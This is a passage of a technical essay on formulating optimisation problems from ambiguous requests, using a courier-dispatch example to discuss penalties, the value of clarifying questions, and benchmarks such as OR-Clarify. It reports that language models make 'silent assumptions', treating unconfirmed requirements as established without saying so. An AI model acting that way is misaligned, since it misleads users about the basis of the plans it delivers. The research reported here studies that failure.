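where lower is better and π(a) may be a possibility or a probability. In their own illustration all losses lie between 0 and 1. With the courier firm's figures, the formula compares a loss of 1,000 with a probability of 0.30 and keeps the smaller number. Breaking N is thus rated 0.30 and breaking R 0.60, and the size of the loss has no effect. If the firm counts its money in units of 10,000, the losses become 0.1 and 0.05. These are now the smaller numbers, so N looks twice as bad as R, where before it looked half as bad. With probability times loss, a change of currency unit rescales all charges equally and leaves the choice of plan as it was.

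### Guessed losses

How well the method works depends on penalty values that nobody has written down. The courier's message gives no indication of what a late delivery costs, and even the firm may not know. In control engineering, where relaxation is routine, *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* describes finding the right degree of softening as usually a matter of trial and error. A controller can be tuned on a simulated plant, but a firm that tried different penalties on its pharmacies would soon lose some of them as customers.

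But a rough estimate is often enough. With the other figures unchanged, plan C remains the best as long as missing a binding noon deadline costs more than about 667 (the estimate is 1,000). The same is true as long as leaving a van out against a binding rule costs less than about 667 (the estimate is 500). The firm therefore only has to judge whether each loss is above or below its break-even figure. The solver can calculate these figures, and the dispatcher can concentrate on the estimates closest to them.

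The regret guarantee for uncertain objectives also applies, because with penalties the uncertainty is now in the objective. If the estimated total of every plan is within 100 of its true expected total, the chosen plan is at most 200 worse than the best. Using hard constraints also involves guessing, since enforcing a doubtful requirement means treating the loss from violating it as infinite, and leaving it out means treating that loss as zero. Both are usually worse guesses than 1,000.

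### Units and duplicates

Weights are easy to get wrong when violations have different units. A linear penalty of 5 per minute equals 300 per hour, but a quadratic penalty of 0.5 per squared minute equals 1,800 per squared hour, because the conversion factor is squared. If a language model writes one line in minutes and another in hours, a penalty can be wrong by a factor of 60 or 3,600, and the program will run without reporting an error.

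The developer can prevent most of these mistakes by stating each loss in money before converting it to a weight. The developer can ask what a 20-minute delay would cost, calculate the charge for that delay with the finished formula, and check that the two agree.

Duplicates are a less obvious problem. Breaking a soft constraint that is stated twice incurs the penalty twice, whereas repeating a hard constraint does no harm because the repeat rules out nothing new. Suppose the model extracts the return to the depot once as "last stop = depot" and again as "all vans at the depot by evening". Plan C's penalty for a single breach is then 600, which raises its total to 1,500, and the solver switches to plan B at 1,300. The system has to merge such duplicates before it adds the penalties, which is as difficult as counting constraints across sampled formulations.

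### Requirements that should have no price

When a penalty replaces a requirement, the solver can violate the requirement if the gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. The hospital rosters of Goel and colleagues use weights of 100 for a missing nurse and 3 for a strong preference, so a solver would leave a shift one nurse short if this satisfied 34 more strong preferences. This situation may never arise with a small staff.

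The courier firm could face the same problem with the eight-hour day. The charge for breaking it is 4,750, while most plans cost around 1,000. But on the day before a holiday, a legal plan might need several hired vans and cost 6,000, while a plan with exhausted drivers costs 1,000. Because the saving of 5,000 exceeds the charge, the solver would break a rule that is 95% likely to be binding.

One possible reply is that the estimated loss was too low and should have included the risk of a disastrous accident caused by a tired driver. This is right in principle, but it requires the firm to put a price on a driver's safety, and that price must be right even for days that nobody had in mind when setting it. Raising the penalty to a very large number brings back the problem with infinite penalties.

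Keeping a few requirements hard and penalising only the rest is more practical. The courier firm could enforce H and charge 300 each for violating N and R. On the ordinary day in the example this costs nothing, because plan C already respects the eight-hour day. Before the holiday the firm would pay 5,000 more than the solver's optimum, which it may well consider worthwhile.

The hard constraints have to be few enough that some plan always satisfies them. If the firm makes both the eight-hour day and the delivery of all 40 parcels hard constraints, a shortage of drivers can still leave it without a plan. The delivery requirement is then the one to relax, with a penalty for each parcel left until the next day, because the firm can always keep to the eight-hour day by delivering fewer parcels. On a very bad day, the solver's plan will show the dispatcher which parcels have to wait.

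## Asking the user which requirements are binding

Penalties and chance constraints help a planner act sensibly when the user's meaning is uncertain, and the planner can also ask the user. A single reply from the dispatcher can settle whether the noon deadline is binding, which no number of sampled formulations can do. But questions take time, and a planner that asks about everything saves the dispatcher little work, so it helps to estimate what an answer is worth before asking.

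### The value of an answer

With expected-cost penalties, the courier firm's best choice without asking is plan C, at an expected total of 1,200. Suppose the planner can ask whether the noon deadline (N) is binding and will get a truthful answer. If it is binding, which has a probability of 0.30, plan C remains the best because it already delivers by noon. If it is not, plan B no longer carries a penalty and costs only 1,000. The expected total with the question is

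0.30 × 1,200 + 0.70 × 1,000 = 1,060

so the answer is worth 140. In general,

value of an answer = lowest expected total now − average of the lowest expected totals after each possible answer

The same calculation for the return to the depot (R) and the eight-hour day (H) gives much lower values:

| Question | Answer that changes the plan | Probability of that answer | Change of plan | Saving | Value |
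|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | not binding | 0.70 | C to B | 200 | 140 |
| R | binding | 0.60 | C to B | 100 | 60 |
| H | not binding | 0.05 | C to D | 250 | 12.5 |

It is more useful to ask about N than about R, because the answer is more likely to change the plan and saves more when it does. This is true even though the planner is less certain about R, since 0.60 is closer to an even chance than 0.30. A system that always asked about its most uncertain requirement would therefore ask about R first. In the extreme case, a requirement that every plan satisfies, such as vans leaving after 6 a.m., is not worth asking about even if there is a 50% chance that it is binding.

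A question is worthwhile if its value exceeds the cost of asking. If an interruption costs the firm 20 in the dispatcher's time, the planner should consider asking about N and R but not about H. If nobody reads messages until after the vans should have left, even asking about N may not be worth the delay.

The value of a question also depends on earlier answers. Once the planner knows that N is not binding, the answer about R is worth 80 instead of 60, because the firm can use plan E, at 800, if the vans may stay out. The planner should therefore ask about N first, and about R only if N is not binding. This takes 1.7 questions on average and lowers the expected total to 1,004.

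A user's answer can correct the estimated loss from breaching a requirement as well as the probability that the requirement is binding. Suppose N is binding and the firm, when asked, insists on R too. Only plan A is then acceptable, at 1,600, whereas plan C would have cost 900 plus an estimated 500 in damage. But a firm that would rather pay 1,600 than leave its vans out must value the breach at 700 or more, so the estimate of 500 was too low and asking about R has not made the firm worse off.

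### Choosing questions when changes may be forbidden

A similar problem arises when a user hasn't told a robot what it may disturb. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the other routes require it to move a box or open a door. The robot treats all these changes as forbidden until the user permits them. This is the same as enforcing every candidate constraint, except that the robot may ask the user a question to find a better plan.

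The robot first works out which changes are worth asking about. It finds the best plan assuming everything is allowed, and notes what that plan would change, in this case the carpet. It then forbids that change and does the same with the next best plan. It repeats this with different combinations of forbidden changes until no new changes appear. One of the boxes and one of the doors never come up, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

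The robot may then ask one question about a limited number of the remaining changes. It has no probabilities, so it considers the worst case for each possible question, which is the situation where a different question of the same size would have led to the greatest improvement over its final plan. The robot asks the question whose worst case is least bad, a criterion known as *minimax regret*.

For the courier firm, the planner would start from plan A, at 1,600. Permission to break N would save 600, R 700 and H 650. If the planner asks about R, the most it can miss is the 650 from H, whereas if it asks about N or H, it can miss the 700 from R. Minimax regret therefore selects R, although the firm is more likely to give permission for N. The average saving is 0.70 × 600 = 420 for N and 0.40 × 700 = 280 for R. Minimax regret is more attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, which is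 reasonable while the calibration of language models on this task remains untested.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small simulated office with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and did so faster. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

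The method improves on a plan that the robot already knows is permitted, but sometimes the robot doesn't know of one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks yes-or-no questions until it has found a permitted plan or shown that none exists. It uses a probability for each answer and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

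Suppose two routes both cross a carpet, and one also requires moving a box while the other requires opening a door. Crossing the carpet has a 0.5 chance of being allowed, and moving the box and opening the door have a 0.6 chance each. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes at once. Always asking about the action most likely to be allowed, which means starting with the box or the door, takes 2.24.

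To find such questions quickly, the robot can give each change a score:

P(allowed) × share of remaining conflicts it would resolve + P(forbidden) × share of remaining plans it would rule out

The conflicts are irreducible infeasible subsets, the minimal groups of prohibitions that rule out every plan. Here there are two, the carpet alone and the box together with the door. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the box and the door each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by this score took close to the optimal number. A refinement that estimates how many questions remain came closer.

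On a day when the courier firm can't hire a van, the quickest order to ask about the requirements is N, then R, then H. The planner stops as soon as one of them turns out not to be binding, which takes 1.48 questions on average. It stops even if another question could lead to a cheaper plan, because the method minimises only the number of questions.

Both methods assume that the user knows the answers, that one answer reveals nothing about another, and that the robot has a complete list of the changes it might make. The last assumption often fails. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that are unaware of their side effects, and such an agent can't ask about them. Similarly, a courier planner can't ask about a requirement that the language model never extracted.

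### Testing whether language models ask

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models notice that something is missing from a request. One of its examples is nearly the same as the courier's R. The user doesn't say whether a courier must return to the starting point, and the model writes a round trip into the problem without asking.

They define when a request is complete. Let P be everything the user has said so far, and let B(P) be the set of plausible ways to fill in the rest. Each completion c leads to a formulation φ(P, c). The request is complete if

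|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

which means that every plausible completion gives the same formulation. The courier's message fails this test, since doubt about three requirements leads to eight formulations. The definition is stricter than a calculation of value, because it counts any difference in the formulation, even one that leaves the plan unchanged. It also depends on what counts as plausible, and a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence.

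Ge and colleagues avoided that difficulty in their benchmark, OR-Clarify, by starting from complete problems and hiding parts of them. They left the business setting and the numbers visible and hid about half of the eligible facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions. A fact was not eligible if the visible text already implied it. For example, 15,000 available production hours already imply an upper limit, but a demand for 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory may deliver some of them late.

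The resulting 100 cases contain 178 hidden facts, between one and five per case. Of these, 158 are core facts, such as whether a route has to end where it began or whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The other 20 are secondary. A second language model plays the user. It is given the hidden facts but answers only the current question. The tested model can ask questions for up to 20 turns and declares when it is ready to formulate the problem. Another model then checks the transcript and gives credit only for questions that identify a specific missing requirement, not for general ones such as "Is there anything else I should know?"

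Four models took the test without special assistance, both in open dialogue and with multiple-choice questions. The best, Opus 4.8, found all the core facts in 58.3% of runs in each setting. With multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro found them all in 50.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 44.9% and GLM-5.1 in 43.4%.

### Unstated assumptions

When a model doesn't ask about a missing fact, it may assume an answer. Ge and colleagues record a *silent assumption* when a model treats a particular answer as established although the user never confirmed it. For example, a model makes a silent assumption if it states that every van returns to the depot without confirmation from the user, but not if it lists the return as an open point. The four models made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions per run, in cases with an average of only 1.78 hidden facts.

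A planner can avoid many of these questions by stating its assumptions and asking the user to correct them. In the benchmark, explicitly checking an assumption earns the same credit as asking a question. This suits requirements whose answers have little value. The answer about the eight-hour day, valued at 12.5, doesn't justify a separate message to the dispatcher, but adding "I have assumed that no driver works more than eight hours" to a message about the noon deadline takes almost no effort. The dispatcher still has to read it, though, and may miss a wrong assumption in a long list of obvious ones.

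### InterOPT

Ge and colleagues also propose InterOPT, a procedure for asking the user questions. In the first stage, the language model looks for gaps and keeps a list throughout the conversation, adding at most three per turn. It searches six categories: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operational constraints, time limits, relationships between parts of the problem, and whether a rule is hard or soft. In the second stage, the model decides whether to continue. If so, it drafts three questions about gaps on the list, and a selection step picks one.

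The selection step favours questions that could change the objective, then those about constraints and the scope of the decision. It doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how much money it would save, so it could easily choose R over N.

In the multiple-choice setting, each question has three suggested answers and a fourth option for the user's own correction. This last option matters. None of the three suggestions was right in 132 of 1,129 audited answers, and a version that forced the user to pick the closest one found fewer facts. In open dialogue, Ge and colleagues compared InterOPT with several alternatives, including the interview stage of a modelling system called ORPilot and GATE, a general method for eliciting preferences. All the methods used DeepSeek V4 Pro:

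| Setting | Method | Runs with all core facts found | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Baseline | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| Open dialogue | Baseline | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Open dialogue | InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Open dialogue | GATE | 56.0% | 4.8 | 0.41 |
| Open dialogue | ORPilot | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |

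With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT recovered about 1.23 hidden facts per run across all runs, compared with 0.92 for the baseline, but it asked 7.7 more questions per run, or roughly 25 for each extra fact. Simulated users don't tire of answering, but a real dispatcher might stop replying or start agreeing to everything.

In open dialogue, InterOPT often stopped too early. It signalled that it was ready in nearly every run, and the judging model rated this premature in 41% of them. The list of gaps doesn't prevent this, because the model may stop while some gaps are still open.

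These results provide little evidence about how methods handle requirements and preferences in particular, because the main tables have no separate score for the hard-or-soft category. A method could do well overall and still rarely ask whether "should" means "must".

### Letting users label their requirements

A planner doesn't have to guess which requirements are binding if users specify this from the start. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planning tool in which users type each requirement in ordinary language and mark it as hard or soft. An earlier version had a slider for strictness, but users found it difficult to choose a number and predict its effect.

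U-Define translates hard requirements into linear temporal logic, as in the table-laying experiment, and then back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm them. A language model writes three plans. A *model checker*, a program that goes through a plan state by state, lists the hard requirements each plan breaks. For the soft requirements, a language model gives each plan one to five stars and an explanation. The user can then revise the requirements and ask for new plans. Unlike a solver, U-Define doesn't guarantee that any of the three plans satisfies all the hard requirements.

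In the first study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the tool. They rated the full version, which had both hard and soft requirements, as more useful and more satisfying than the version with neither, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. They also rated it higher than the version with only hard requirements. They needed fewer corrections with the full version than with the version that had only soft requirements, but didn't rate it significantly higher. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the labels matched what users would have accepted.

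The participants had several difficulties:

- Checking the hard rules took about three minutes each time, which discouraged people from experimenting.
- Six participants were especially frustrated when the tool misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected strict enforcement.
- The star ratings were often unhelpful. A plan could get five stars for its soft requirements while breaking hard ones.

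In the second study, six professionals planned tasks from their own work, including a construction schedule and a graduation ceremony. They relied mainly on hard requirements, such as budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft ones blank because they found them more difficult to express. All six had trouble collecting and entering their many hard requirements. They followed some so routinely that they couldn't recall them when asked. The tool also lacked background knowledge that they took for granted. For example, it interpreted "one year" as twelve months when the user meant a nine-month academic year.

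For the courier firm, labels would remove most of the doubt about N, because the dispatcher would have to choose one when typing the sentence. They would help less with R, because if the vans have always come back at night, the dispatcher may not think to enter a rule about it. Lee and colleagues suggest templates and saved sets of rules for this problem. A language model could also draft a list of candidate rules for the dispatcher to label.

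### Showing several formulations

Users can also choose between finished proposals. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) explains that a robot unsure about its operator's goals can limit its multiple-choice questions to choices between plans without making them less useful. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) applies a similar idea to formulations, presenting a small portfolio of candidates for a person to review.

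A language model first generates many formulations, each with a probability p. An evaluator, which can be the same model with different instructions, ranks them from best to worst. The portfolio takes them in this order and stops at the first k for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ 1 − α

where α is a number the user chooses. A smaller α gives a larger portfolio.

Suppose the evaluator ranks the courier firm's eight possible formulations by their probabilities, and α is 0.20. The portfolio then contains H with R (39.9%), H alone (26.6%) and all three requirements (17.1%), which lead to plans B, E and A. By choosing one of these plans, the dispatcher gives information about both N and R. But the portfolio lacks the formulation with H and N (11.4%), and therefore plan C. That is the right plan if the pharmacies need their parcels by noon and the vans may stay out. Lowering α to 0.05 would add this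 formulation.

Straitouri and colleagues prove two guarantees about a portfolio's *coverage*. If the portfolio contains k formulations, its coverage is the share of the k best ones, in people's judgement, that it includes. If the evaluator ranks all formulations exactly as people would, the coverage is 100%. If the generator never gives a worse formulation a higher probability than a better one, and α is below 0.5, then

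coverage > (1 − 2α) / k

whatever the evaluator does. Since the right-hand side is always less than 1/k, the second guarantee ensures only that the portfolio contains at least one of the k best formulations. In a portfolio of five, that could be the fifth best.

The conditions are also hard to meet. If the generator wrongly treats the firm's vans as returning at night, an evaluator based on the same model will probably make the same error. Neither condition then holds, and the portfolio may contain several versions of that error.

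In simulations, portfolios did better than the second guarantee requires, even when the generator only roughly followed people's preferences. Straitouri and colleagues also tested the method on 25 written optimisation problems. They used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, both to generate 50 formulations of each problem and as the evaluator. A larger model, gpt-5.4, scored the formulations with access to the correct solution. The worst formulation in a portfolio generally scored higher than the worst in a random selection of the same size. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether a dispatcher could tell the right formulation from a wrong one. Each problem also came with a reference solution, whereas a portfolio would be most useful for requests with several reasonable readings.

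### Unreliable answers and the effect of prices

The calculation at the start assumed correct answers, but the dispatcher may not know whether a pharmacy insists on noon. If the dispatcher answers wrongly one time in ten, whichever answer is correct, the value of asking about N falls from 140 to 102. The question is still worth asking, provided the planner allows for a possible mistake. The dispatcher should also be able to answer "I don't know", so that a guess doesn't become a hard constraint.

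Some users will call every requirement essential, since saying so takes no effort. If the dispatcher calls all three requirements essential and the planner takes the answers literally, the firm gets plan A at 1,600. If the planner had not asked, the firm would have had plan C at an expected total of 1,200.

Other users change their minds when they see a plan. In the first U-Define study, five of the 12 participants moved wishes from soft to hard after finding that the plan hadn't satisfied those wishes well enough. A high price can instead make a supposedly firm requirement negotiable.

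The planner can handle much of this by showing how much each requirement adds to the cost. With the eight-hour day fixed, the dispatcher would see that the cheapest plan costs 800, or 900 with noon deliveries, 1,000 with the vans back at the depot, and 1,600 with both. The planner has to show the combined cost too, because adding the two separate increases to 800 gives only 1,100.

A dispatcher who has called everything essential now has to decide whether noon deliveries are worth 600 on top of the return to the depot. If not, the deadline was a soft constraint, and the planner has learned that missing it costs the firm less than 600. That limit is more useful for setting a penalty than another "yes, it's important". Prices also help a dispatcher who doesn't know the answer decide whether to find out. If noon deliveries cost nothing extra, there is no need to phone the pharmacies, but a possible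 saving of 600 justifies a few calls.

There is little evidence on how well this works. Lee and colleagues suggest previewing how a change to the rules would affect the plan, but they didn't test the idea. Users who are shown prices can also be tempted to give up requirements that aren't theirs to waive. If the firm wants both noon deliveries and the return to the depot, dropping the eight-hour day would save 650. A dispatcher under pressure to cut costs might accept that offer, so the planner shouldn't make it unless someone with the authority to decide has confirmed that the eight-hour limit isn't required by law.
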